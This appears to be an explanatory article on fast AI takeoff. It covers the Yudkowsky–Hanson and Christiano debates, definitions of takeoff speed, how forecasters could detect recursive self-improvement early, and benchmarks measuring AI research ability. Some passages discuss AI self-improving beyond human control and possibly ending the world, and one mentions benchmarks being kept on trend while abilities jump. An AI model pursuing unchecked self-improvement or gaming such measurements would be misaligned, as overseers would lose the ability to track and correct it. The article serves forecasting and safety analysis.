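# Milestones that would indicate rapid AI self-improvement ("FOOM")

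## Fast takeoff and the search for early signs of it

Fast takeoff, nicknamed "FOOM", is a hypothetical, very rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), over months or less, driven by AI systems that improve AI. AI companies already use their own models to help build the next ones, so forecasters have begun to look for milestones that would show such a rise beginning. A milestone here is a specified event or measured level that people can verify. An ordinary benchmark score is a poor milestone for this purpose because it only measures what a model can do on the day of the test, and the dispute is over whether each improvement makes the next one come faster.

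### Where the idea comes from

The argument predates the term "FOOM". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quoted Alan Turing as writing in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The early computer scientist I. J. Good later proposed a mechanism. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

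Good's argument is weakest where he says an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that designs better than people do will produce some improvement, but Good's definition doesn't settle how large it will be or how much harder the next one will be to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion may not happen if good ideas become scarcer as research goes on, or if progress has to wait for something the machine cannot supply.

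The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps build better AI, which then helps more. In late 2008 he debated the prospect with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, and the exchange later became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Yudkowsky argues from history. Natural selection produced cats and human brains, but these hardly ever changed how natural selection works. Human brains then produced science and technology, which build on themselves, yet the brain itself has changed little since farming began. In both cases, the process making the improvements sat on a protected level that its products barely affected. An AI able to rewrite its own design would have no protected level, so past growth rates would be a bad guide to its progress. Yudkowsky conceded that this was reasoning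 by analogy, good at best for qualitative predictions. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) predicted that a process capable of improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM", with very little chance of human-scale progress in between. By "fast" Yudkowsky meant weeks or hours, according to a passage reprinted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, and the resulting system would be far smarter than anything else around.

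Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools using those same tools, in private, until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he found was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a big community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak to be a fair test, since very little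 of what the team produced improved the minds doing the work.

Hanson also thought change could be fast. He and Yudkowsky debated his forecast, based on earlier jumps in economic growth, that the economy might come to double every month. They disagreed about whether the gains would accumulate inside one project, which affects where to look for early signs. On Yudkowsky's view, the evidence would be inside a single organisation, possibly for only a few weeks, while on Hanson's it would spread across many firms and show up in ordinary economic statistics.

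### Two definitions of takeoff speed

Neither debater had a test that could settle the matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later sorted takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). But Daniel Kokotajlo observed in an article for the research group AI Impacts that writers seldom say exactly what counts as a takeoff.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposed a test that uses only world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The four years must end before the one year starts, since otherwise a single explosive year could satisfy both conditions. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for doubling in one year. At 3% a year, doubling takes roughly 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore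 still be the fastest economic change on record, and it is slow only in the sense that the world would get a few years of extraordinary growth before the explosive kind.

Kokotajlo checked the same pattern against estimates of past world output, looking for any doubling that was not preceded by another that took at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one from 4,000 to 3,000 BC and the other from 10,000 to 4,000 BC, a period that included the beginnings of agriculture and for which records are sparse. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore have hardly any precedent, and none short enough to fit within a human lifetime.

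In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson bases his test on what AI could do rather than on what happens in the economy. He defines takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so even a plumber's work includes some. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone now doing those tasks.

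Davidson admitted that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so 20% corresponds to about $10 trillion a year.

To estimate how long going from 20% to 100% would take, Davidson measured the distance in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles when a better method reaches the same level with half the compute. One simple way to track it is the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that this fell by a factor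 of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. A company that also increased its training compute tenfold over those years would have 7,000 times as much effective compute as it started with.

Davidson guessed that full automation would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as 20% automation, with anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. On his best-guess inputs, human investment alone would close that gap in about 12 years. When the model also let partly capable AI speed up research and the wider economy, the time fell to about 5 years. Varying all the uncertain inputs together lowered the median to about 3 years, with a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than ten months and a similar chance of one longer than a decade. That range is too wide to rely much on the median. The drop from 12 years to 5 is more informative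 because it shows how much of the expected speed comes from AI contributing to its own development.

### Speed is separate from dates

Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2028 and all of them in 2043. That takeoff comes early and lasts fifteen years. Suppose instead that AI does not reach the 20% line until January 2055 and reaches 100% that September. That one comes late and lasts eight months. Someone who expects powerful AI soon may therefore expect it to arrive gradually, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out a case that this combination might be the safest one available. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly Davidson's 100% level.)

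The arrival date of powerful AI and the speed of takeoff are related. In Open Philanthropy's model, if full automation is easier, the distance from 20% to 100% automation is shorter, and companies have more room to cross it quickly by putting a larger fraction of the world's chips into one training run. News that powerful AI is closer than people thought is therefore also weak evidence for a fast takeoff, but only under assumptions like these.

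### What AI research consists of

Both sides of the argument depend on AI research and development (AI R&D), which is all the work of making better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a closed July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government and universities, divides this work between research scientists and research engineers. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, assemble data and make everything run more efficiently.

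A typical project begins when someone suspects that, say, a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. The group designs, writes and runs a small trial, then argues about whether the gain is real and would hold at full size. If they think it would, the change goes into the next large training run. There is also a good deal of work outside this core, such as raising money and buying and maintaining chips.

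Toner and colleagues ranked the tasks roughly by how hard they seem to automate. From easiest to hardest, they are software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. AI took on the easiest tasks first. One workshop participant from a leading company had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could build. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that by October 2026 several leading companies were reporting that AI generated most of their new code, while no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors.

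### Four claims under one name

Whether those facts amount to recursive self-improvement depends on what the speaker means by the phrase. People use it for at least four claims, which Cunningham and colleagues define separately.

The mildest claim about AI self-improvement is that AI assists AI research, creating a feedback loop in which what a system produces today becomes an input to the system tomorrow. This has been true for a long time, and most technologies have similar feedback loops, so it cannot by itself be a sign of FOOM.

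A bolder claim is that AI could do all of the research on its own, making improvements at least as good as those human researchers make, at equal cost. This claim is only about capability, since companies might still keep people in the work because they adopt AI slowly or because regulation requires it.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress speeds up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Full automation does not guarantee it. Toner and colleagues describe one scenario in which AI does more and more of the research but each round of effort yields less progress, so capability levels off. In another, AI speeds up some tasks, but the tasks left to people limit the overall speed. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at their old speed, the work would go only ten times as fast. In a third, automation keeps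 uncovering new kinds of work that only people can do. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be strengthening.

The last claim is an intelligence explosion in the mathematical sense, where capability goes to infinity in finite time. Acceleration alone does not imply that. If capability doubles in one year, then in half a year, then in a quarter, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit inside two years. If the doublings instead take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, progress still accelerates forever, but the total time grows without limit, so capability is finite on any given date. No physical system reaches infinity, so the strict definition can describe how capability grows over some period but not where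 that growth ends. A burst of acceleration that carried AI far past human ability in a few months and then ran out would still count as FOOM.

### Why forecasters want early signs

Christiano's test uses world output, which statisticians already measure, but it would identify a fast takeoff only after output had doubled within a single year, too late to serve as a warning. It might also miss a fast takeoff entirely. Davidson noted in the Open Philanthropy report that AI capability might grow explosively with little or delayed effect on output, because of bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy. In an earlier exchange with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. Davidson's own test avoids the delay but is hard to apply, since nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks against which to score AI.

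Secrecy makes the delay worse. Participants at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but broadly agreed that AI research could accelerate enormously inside companies with few visible effects outside until the resulting systems were deployed in the wider world. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by the leading companies on how much of their research AI does, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's ideas.

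Better reporting would help, though perhaps less than hoped. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau can each explain away evidence that doesn't fit their view. When AI fails at a task, for example, one observer may see a lasting bottleneck and another a software glitch that will soon disappear. There is also a trade-off between early and realistic evidence. Benchmarks give earlier warning because they can measure a capability before anyone adopts it, but they do not reproduce real working conditions. Records of how companies use AI reflect those conditions but come later.

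The useful signs therefore appear in AI research itself, before any effect on the economy, and they are stronger the more directly they show research accelerating. The earliest sign is that AI can do research tasks in tests. Next, companies use what it produces, for instance by running an AI-written algorithm in their data centres. AI may then do a large share of the research, though this may not speed up research overall. The strongest sign would be that improvements lead to further improvements, enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips.

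## What makes a forecasting question sensitive to takeoff speed

Some of these signs should change a forecaster's mind about takeoff speed much more than others. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If an event is eight times as probable in a world heading for a fast takeoff as in one heading for a gradual takeoff, its likelihood ratio is 8. If it is about equally probable in both, the ratio is close to 1 and the event is hardly evidence, even if it is impressive engineering. A forecasting question is sensitive to takeoff speed when at least one realistic answer has a likelihood ratio far from 1.

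To use the ratio, a forecaster writes the starting belief as odds and multiplies them by the ratio. A 30% chance of fast takeoff is odds of 3 to 7. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 8 turns those into 24 to 7, or 24 chances in 31, which is about 77%.

The table compares two questions, using invented numbers. Question A is whether a company will deploy an algorithm that AI wrote (this has already happened). Question B is whether algorithmic progress will become much faster and stay that way. In both cases, the forecaster starts with a 30% probability of fast takeoff.

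| Illustrative numbers | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes if takeoff is fast | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Probability of yes if takeoff is gradual | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 1.02 | 8 |
| Belief in fast takeoff after a yes | 30.4% | 77% |
| Belief in fast takeoff after a no | 12.5% | 21% |

A yes to question A would barely change the forecaster's belief. A no would change it substantially, but the forecaster gives that answer only a 2.4% chance. On average, the answer to question A moves the forecaster's belief by less than one percentage point, compared with almost fifteen for question B.

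Question B is useful even though, in this example, the answer is probably no under either kind of takeoff. Its usefulness depends most on the 0.05 probability of a yes under a gradual takeoff. If that probability were 0.20, the ratio would drop to 2, and a yes would raise the forecaster's probability of a fast takeoff only to 46%. People who disagree about takeoff can therefore accept the same measurement and still disagree about how likely it would be under a gradual takeoff.

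### A large ratio is not enough

The question also has to resolve early enough to be useful. Christiano's test of world output distinguishes slow from fast takeoff almost by definition, but it resolves too late. Question B is more timely because research should speed up before the economy does.

A question's sensitivity also depends on whether something other than the capability of interest could produce a yes. In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman wanted AI milestones in general to be clearly defined, to indicate real effects on the economy and society, to measure the thing of interest directly, and to have no "degenerate solutions", meaning ways of meeting the wording without having the ability.

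A milestone of "the first published book by a computer" would have been met by a degenerate solution in 1984, when a simple program called Racter produced *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*. The book was a stunt, and it probably found a publisher only because a machine had written it. Newman makes a similar point about self-improving AI. A program could meet the milestone of an unsupervised contribution to open-source software by correcting spelling mistakes in the documentation.

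Indirect measures fail in a different way, because they use a test of one ability to measure another. This works for people, in whom the abilities tend to occur together, but it need not work for machines. Chess once seemed a fair test of reasoning, until programs won by searching through huge numbers of moves. GPT-4 passed the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliability that practising law requires.

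Newman proposes measuring AI on real work instead, but he found a problem with this too. For example, a milestone might track the percentage of open requests on public software projects that AI can handle. As AI improves, people will use it to clear those requests, leaving the ones it can't handle, so the score could stay near zero however good AI became. Newman calls such milestones "self-polluting". His friend David Glazer suggested counting the share of *closed* requests that AI had resolved without help, which avoids this problem but gives a late and noisy figure. Any measure of how much AI research AI can do has the same weakness, because researchers will move on to whatever AI still does badly.

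Newman thought that only two of his milestones met every criterion. These were acing the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, and doing the laundry in an unfamiliar house. Both are good milestones for tracking progress toward real-world impact, which was his purpose. They are poor milestones for judging takeoff speed because AI could reach either of them years before a takeoff, whether gradual or fast.

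A forecasting question must also have an answer that someone can observe. Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, thought the most important question was probably how much AI is accelerating AI R&D, but doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to tell. He therefore listed indicators the public could watch, including AI agents that keep to a plan for hours, growing use beyond early adopters, at least one major technical breakthrough a year, and continued geometric growth in data centre spending.

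Those indicators are meant to show how soon AGI will arrive, and evidence about timing can mislead people about takeoff speed. For example, Newman counts continued growth in spending as a sign that AGI is near. But Christiano's gradual view predicts enormous investment before takeoff, while Yudkowsky's view allows a takeoff without it. Yudkowsky has said that spending above $50 billion on one model would look a little more like Christiano's world than his own. Growth in spending may therefore be evidence that takeoff will be both earlier and slower.

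### Intervals and conditional questions

The answer to a question about a single date depends on both when takeoff starts and how long it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks is equally likely to arrive in any of the twenty years from 2027 to 2046. Full automation follows one year later if takeoff is fast and six years later if it is gradual.

The question "Will AI be able to automate all cognitive tasks by the end of 2036?" resolves yes in a fast takeoff if the 20% milestone arrives by 2035, which has a probability of 45%. In a gradual takeoff, the milestone must arrive by 2030, which has a probability of 20%. A yes therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 and would raise the forecaster's probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 49%. Most of the information in the answer is about when the takeoff starts rather than how fast it is.

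Asking instead whether full automation will follow within three years of the 20% milestone removes the dependence on the starting date. In this simplified example, the answer fully distinguishes fast from gradual takeoff. If, more realistically, a yes had an 80% chance under fast takeoff and a 10% chance under gradual takeoff, the ratio would be 8, as good as question B. Davidson defines takeoff speed as an interval like this one, and Christiano's definition compares two intervals, so neither depends on calendar dates.

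The drawback is that nobody learns the answer until some time after the first milestone. A conditional question at least gets forecasts on record earlier, for example "If AI reaches the first milestone by 2032, will it reach the second within twelve months?" If the first milestone doesn't arrive by 2032, the question is void and nobody's score changes. Two people who disagree by twenty years about when AI will arrive can then still compare their views on takeoff speed.

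However, the condition is itself evidence about takeoff speed, because in Davidson's model an early first milestone weakly suggests a fast takeoff. A forecaster may therefore give different answers for a first milestone in 2028 and one in 2045. Asking for both is useful because the difference shows how much the forecaster's belief in a fast takeoff depends on the first milestone coming early.

Forecasters can also look for acceleration without predicting dates, by checking whether the intervals between equal steps are shrinking. Christiano once sketched how this might look if AI overtook people at improving AI. The output of AI systems would double once a year for several years, and after AI took over the work, the next doublings would take six months and then three.

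Even so, one short gap between milestones can have an ordinary cause. Go programs had improved at a fairly steady rate for decades before the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat a world champion in 2016, and then AlphaZero. Christiano guessed that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He attributed the jump largely to money and effort, since hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind put in a large team and far more computing power. The jump didn't mean that Go programs had begun to speed up their own improvement, so an interval question about AI research also needs some check on spending and staff.

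### The search for a bet in 2021

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find questions they would answer differently because of their views on takeoff. Yudkowsky had been saying that people who believed in gradual takeoff were the kind of people who were surprised by AlphaGo and by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Christiano thought this was nonsense, and easy to claim afterwards when nobody had written down their expectations. He offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose.

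Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought AI would eventually be able to improve itself explosively. They also agreed that an AI able to do it in two hours would come after one able to do it in two years, but disagreed about how long after. Christiano pictured the time AI would need to "foom" without human help falling smoothly, perhaps by half each year. AI would take over its own development at about the point when it could do the work as fast as people. Yudkowsky expected a threshold, like the one in a nuclear pile, where the chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and grows exponentially if it produces 1.001. He thought AI could similarly go from being unable to sustain its own improvement to doing it very fast, with little in between.

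The two men clearly disagreed, but about a period that had not begun. Both expected to forecast the next few years by extending existing trends, so they kept arriving at the same answers.

World growth was the most natural subject for Christiano to bet on. He thought it very likely that output would grow by 10% in some year before AI became able to destroy humanity, as Yudkowsky expected it to do. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like Christiano's prediction coming true. But Yudkowsky could not win the bet, because the absence of growth would prove him right only when it was too late to collect. Christiano later suggested a version with a date, giving a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky would win if explosive growth was so near that four such years could no longer come before it, for instance if output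 rose 50% in one year after rising less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that paying out just before the end was unsatisfying.

Yudkowsky suggested events that would make him think Christiano was right: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the world economy doubling within four years. Christiano expected only the last. He doubted that many programmers would ever earn that much, and thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on a model until the dangerous period was over.

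They also discussed income from Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. Christiano expected it to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if the technology either stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, and he might bet on "literally anything else". That bet did not suit Christiano, who wanted to bet against sudden jumps in value and was no more surprised than Yudkowsky when products failed. Income was also a doubtful measure, since competition could hold down a company's earnings while its product became far more useful.

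A more promising idea was to ask how much a single discovery could improve AI. Christiano said that within a few years he would be very surprised if one clever innovation, cheap to find, helped as much as quadrupling the computing power. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, easily passed that mark in 2017. By Christiano's reading of the original results, it matched earlier translation systems with about a hundredth of the computing power for English to German and about a tenth for English to French. He expected such gains to shrink as the field became more crowded, while Yudkowsky expected more of them. This matters for takeoff speed because large gains from small discoveries are one way for AI to improve suddenly. The two never agreed on which measurements would count, and Yudkowsky worried that developers could keep a popular benchmark on its trend while the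 abilities people cared about changed abruptly.

Yudkowsky also asked whether a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before AI had visibly raised world economic growth. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought an early proof would look more like his world, but he put the chance of any automated proof before the end of the world at only 40% to 65%, depending on how soon the end came. By those figures, an early proof was at most about twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, and Christiano soon added that one would not surprise him much.

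### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did bet on one disagreement, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest that gives school students two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Yudkowsky said he could imagine AI winning a gold medal by 2024. Christiano put the probability of that at about 1%, and at under 4% by the end of 2025. The forecasting site Metaculus then stood at about 8%, and Yudkowsky said his own figure was at least 16%.

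Christiano raised his probability after looking through old papers. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the final terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky 16%, that an AI built before the contest would win gold, within the time limits, at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. On a simple scoring rule, a yes would double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's, while a no would favour Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1.

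Christiano also said in advance how losing would change his views, which is rarer and more useful than the bet itself. He might raise his probability of a hard (that is, fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Combined with his 8% forecast, this means he gave a gold medal roughly a 13% chance in worlds heading for a hard takeoff and a 6% chance in the others. If no AI won gold, he only had to lower his 30% to about 28% to be consistent. He reasoned that a win would suggest progress depended more on how much effort people chose to put in than on slow, steady improvement as models grew.

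A former Olympiad silver medallist commented on Christiano's post that some problems are hard for teenagers but easy for specialised software. Existing equation solvers could handle most of the geometry once someone had translated it into algebra. In a year like 2015, a purpose-built program might have scored 35 points out of 42 without the inventiveness needed for the hardest problem. Christiano had tried to guard against this by separately forecasting a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, but commenters found that his rule for identifying that problem could also select one that suited machines.

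The deadline was also disputed. Yudkowsky had once said the capability would exist "by end of 2025", which could allow an attempt months after the contest, but the bet specified an AI built beforehand. The difference mattered for a public prediction market on Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, where Christiano posted his rules for conceding. The AI could write many candidate proofs but had to choose one for grading, with no partial credit. Its developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. Christiano said he would have given a 10% chance instead of 8% if the AI had been allowed until the end of the year.

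In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the announcement, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI said it had not used a narrow method designed for the task, so the model was not the kind of specialised solver that had worried the commenters. The Manifold market later resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

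Yudkowsky won, but the result is weak evidence about takeoff, as Christiano had warned beforehand. He was relying on an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in automated proof, and its economic value was small, so a sudden advance there would not contradict his claim that progress is smooth in crowded and valuable fields. He also thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods.

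He later attributed his low forecast partly to the common mistake of overestimating how hard tasks are in a subject one knows well (he had competed in the Olympiad himself). But he also said, before the 2025 result, that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so his miss was also good evidence that mathematical AI was arriving early. Like most questions with a single date, the bet was a flawed test of takeoff speed, because its outcome provided no information about whether AI had begun to speed up its own development.

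### Whether fast takeoff predicts anything beforehand

One explanation for the limited results of 2021 is that the fast view implies nothing about the years before takeoff. If AI changes everything only after crossing some threshold, any earlier trend in income, benchmarks or growth is consistent with that view. Critics say this lets its proponents avoid ever being wrong. Defenders answer that a theory about one event need not predict others.

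Christiano tried to estimate how much the odds of fast takeoff should fall as AI income grows without a takeoff. On the gradual view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they will earn less, though nobody says how much less. Suppose believers in fast takeoff think the peak before takeoff could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Once income passes $1 billion, which Christiano guessed would happen in about 2023, two of the six steps have gone by without a takeoff. The probability of that was two-thirds on the fast view and nearly 1 on the gradual view, so the evidence favours gradual takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion the factor is 3. A forecaster who began at 30% for fast takeoff would drop to 22% at $1 billion and 12.5% at $100 billion.

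In reply, a sceptic compared belief in fast takeoff to the law of conservation of energy. The law does not give a half-life for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, but no one counts this against it or claims it predicts every half-life equally. Similarly, someone might believe that today's language models are not early versions of AGI, and forecast the models' revenue by studying the markets for them.

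Christiano answered that the comparison works only for a view that makes no claim about takeoff speed. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect that earlier AI will *not* transform the world first, since otherwise the takeoff would be gradual by definition. Some level of earlier impact must therefore count against a fast takeoff. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may set that level high, perhaps between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, but then has to explain why AI could earn the first sum and not the second. Christiano saw one good way to avoid this problem, which is to believe that AGI is coming so soon that earlier systems won't have time to earn much, but then the real disagreement is about when AGI will arrive.

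Christiano's reply refutes the claim that *nothing* before takeoff could be evidence, but his numbers favour the gradual view too much. As the sceptic noted, translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and people had known for decades that software could do some of that work. Hardly anyone who believed in fast takeoff would have expected AI income to stop below $1 billion. The first few steps on his scale should therefore count for little, and the last few for much more.

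Christiano conceded that evidence of this kind can shift belief in only one direction. If Alice says the world will end at one o'clock and Bob says it could end at any moment between noon and one, every uneventful minute after noon counts slightly against Bob. Similarly, the answers to questions about AI's earnings can gradually reduce belief in a fast takeoff, but they cannot increase it until takeoff is under way.

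Evidence for a fast takeoff has to come from events that would be unlikely in a gradual one, and Christiano named a few in 2021. He would be surprised if AI could fully replace programmers while companies were still spending little on improving it, or if a laboratory like DeepMind produced a single demonstration worth ten times what the laboratory had spent on research. In both cases capability would have far outpaced investment, and he expected investors to prevent that by investing early.

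## Benchmarks of AI research skill and what a high score leaves open

The earliest sign on the list is a model that does well on tests of AI research. Such a test, called a research benchmark, consists of a task, a limit on time or computing power, a baseline for comparison (often human), and a rule for scoring the result.

OpenAI's NanoGPT test is a simple example. An AI agent, a model that can run programs and act on the results, receives one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) and a script that trains a small language model. The agent tries to change the script so that training reaches a set level of accuracy sooner. The score is the fraction of the original training time saved, so cutting training from ten minutes to nine scores 10%.

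According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the original script. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July 2026, scored 9.69%, which means its solution was about 1.1 times as fast as the original. Comparing Sol with one researcher on the same budget, rather than with the best solution anyone has found, could give a very different result.

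### Four older tests

OpenAI published MLE-bench in 2024, using machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. OpenAI has since replaced the saturated tasks, where models already score about as high as they can. The revised version has 72 problems, some from 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI says it is already closer to saturation than the original was. It ranks each answer against strong solutions that OpenAI generated with extra computing power, so the score no longer measures how a model compares with people.

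CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. The success rate was roughly 20% in 2024, according to *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Models saturated the test fifteen months later.

RE-Bench (2024) consists of open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, and PaperBench (2025) has agents replicate research papers from scratch. Both measured people and agents on a range of budgets. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, still cites them for the finding that agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. Neither is in the set of tests that OpenAI adopted in July 2026.

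OpenAI dropped two of its own tests at the same time. Models had nearly saturated one, and the other turned out to contain problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. When tests last only a year or two, it is hard to tell whether progress on them is accelerating.

### Anthropic's three tests

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

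Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The result doesn't mean that the company can now train its models 52 times as fast. Anthropic considers the comparisons between models, and with a person, more informative than the number. They show that within a year Claude went from roughly matching a skilled person to far surpassing one at this kind of work, where someone else has set the goal and a program can check the answer.

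Anthropic also tested judgement, using real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour, gave various Claude models the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

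Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so a score above 50% does not mean that the model has better judgement than they do. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong on one decision in five, a model that won 64% of those and 20% of the rest would beat them on about 29% of all decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful than either figure alone, but it amounts to about 17 cases, and a Claude model was the judge.

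Anthropic's third test was closer to a complete research project. Agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected result (the floor) was the weak model's performance alone, and the highest (the ceiling) was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. A method's score was the share of the gap between the floor and the ceiling that it closed. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, closing 23% of the gap would give 64.6%, and closing 97% would give 79.4%.

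Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. At $150 an hour, METR's estimate of a junior AI researcher's pay, two people working 40 hours each would cost $12,000 before any computing. The agents cost about as much as the people but worked about ten times as many hours.

The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, which makes this much stronger evidence of research ability than faster code is. But their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so some of the gain may have been specific to the test. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which gave the agents a clear target that researchers often have to find for themselves.

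### OpenAI's RSI Index

OpenAI combines several tests into an RSI Index, named after recursive self-improvement. In this case the term means only that a model can do tasks that help build other models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for Sol and its cheaper siblings Terra and Luna, gave these results:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
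| Debugging real research experiments | 50% | 50.8% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Writing fast code for OpenAI's own chips | 29.3% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| Training a small language model faster (NanoGPT) | 2.65% | 1.66% | 14.5% | 9.69% |
| Improving an existing model by further training | 38.8% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 41.9% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

The debugging test uses 41 real bugs that came up in OpenAI's experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI thinks debugging skill could give early warning of wider research ability, because debugging mostly requires searching through a lot of information.

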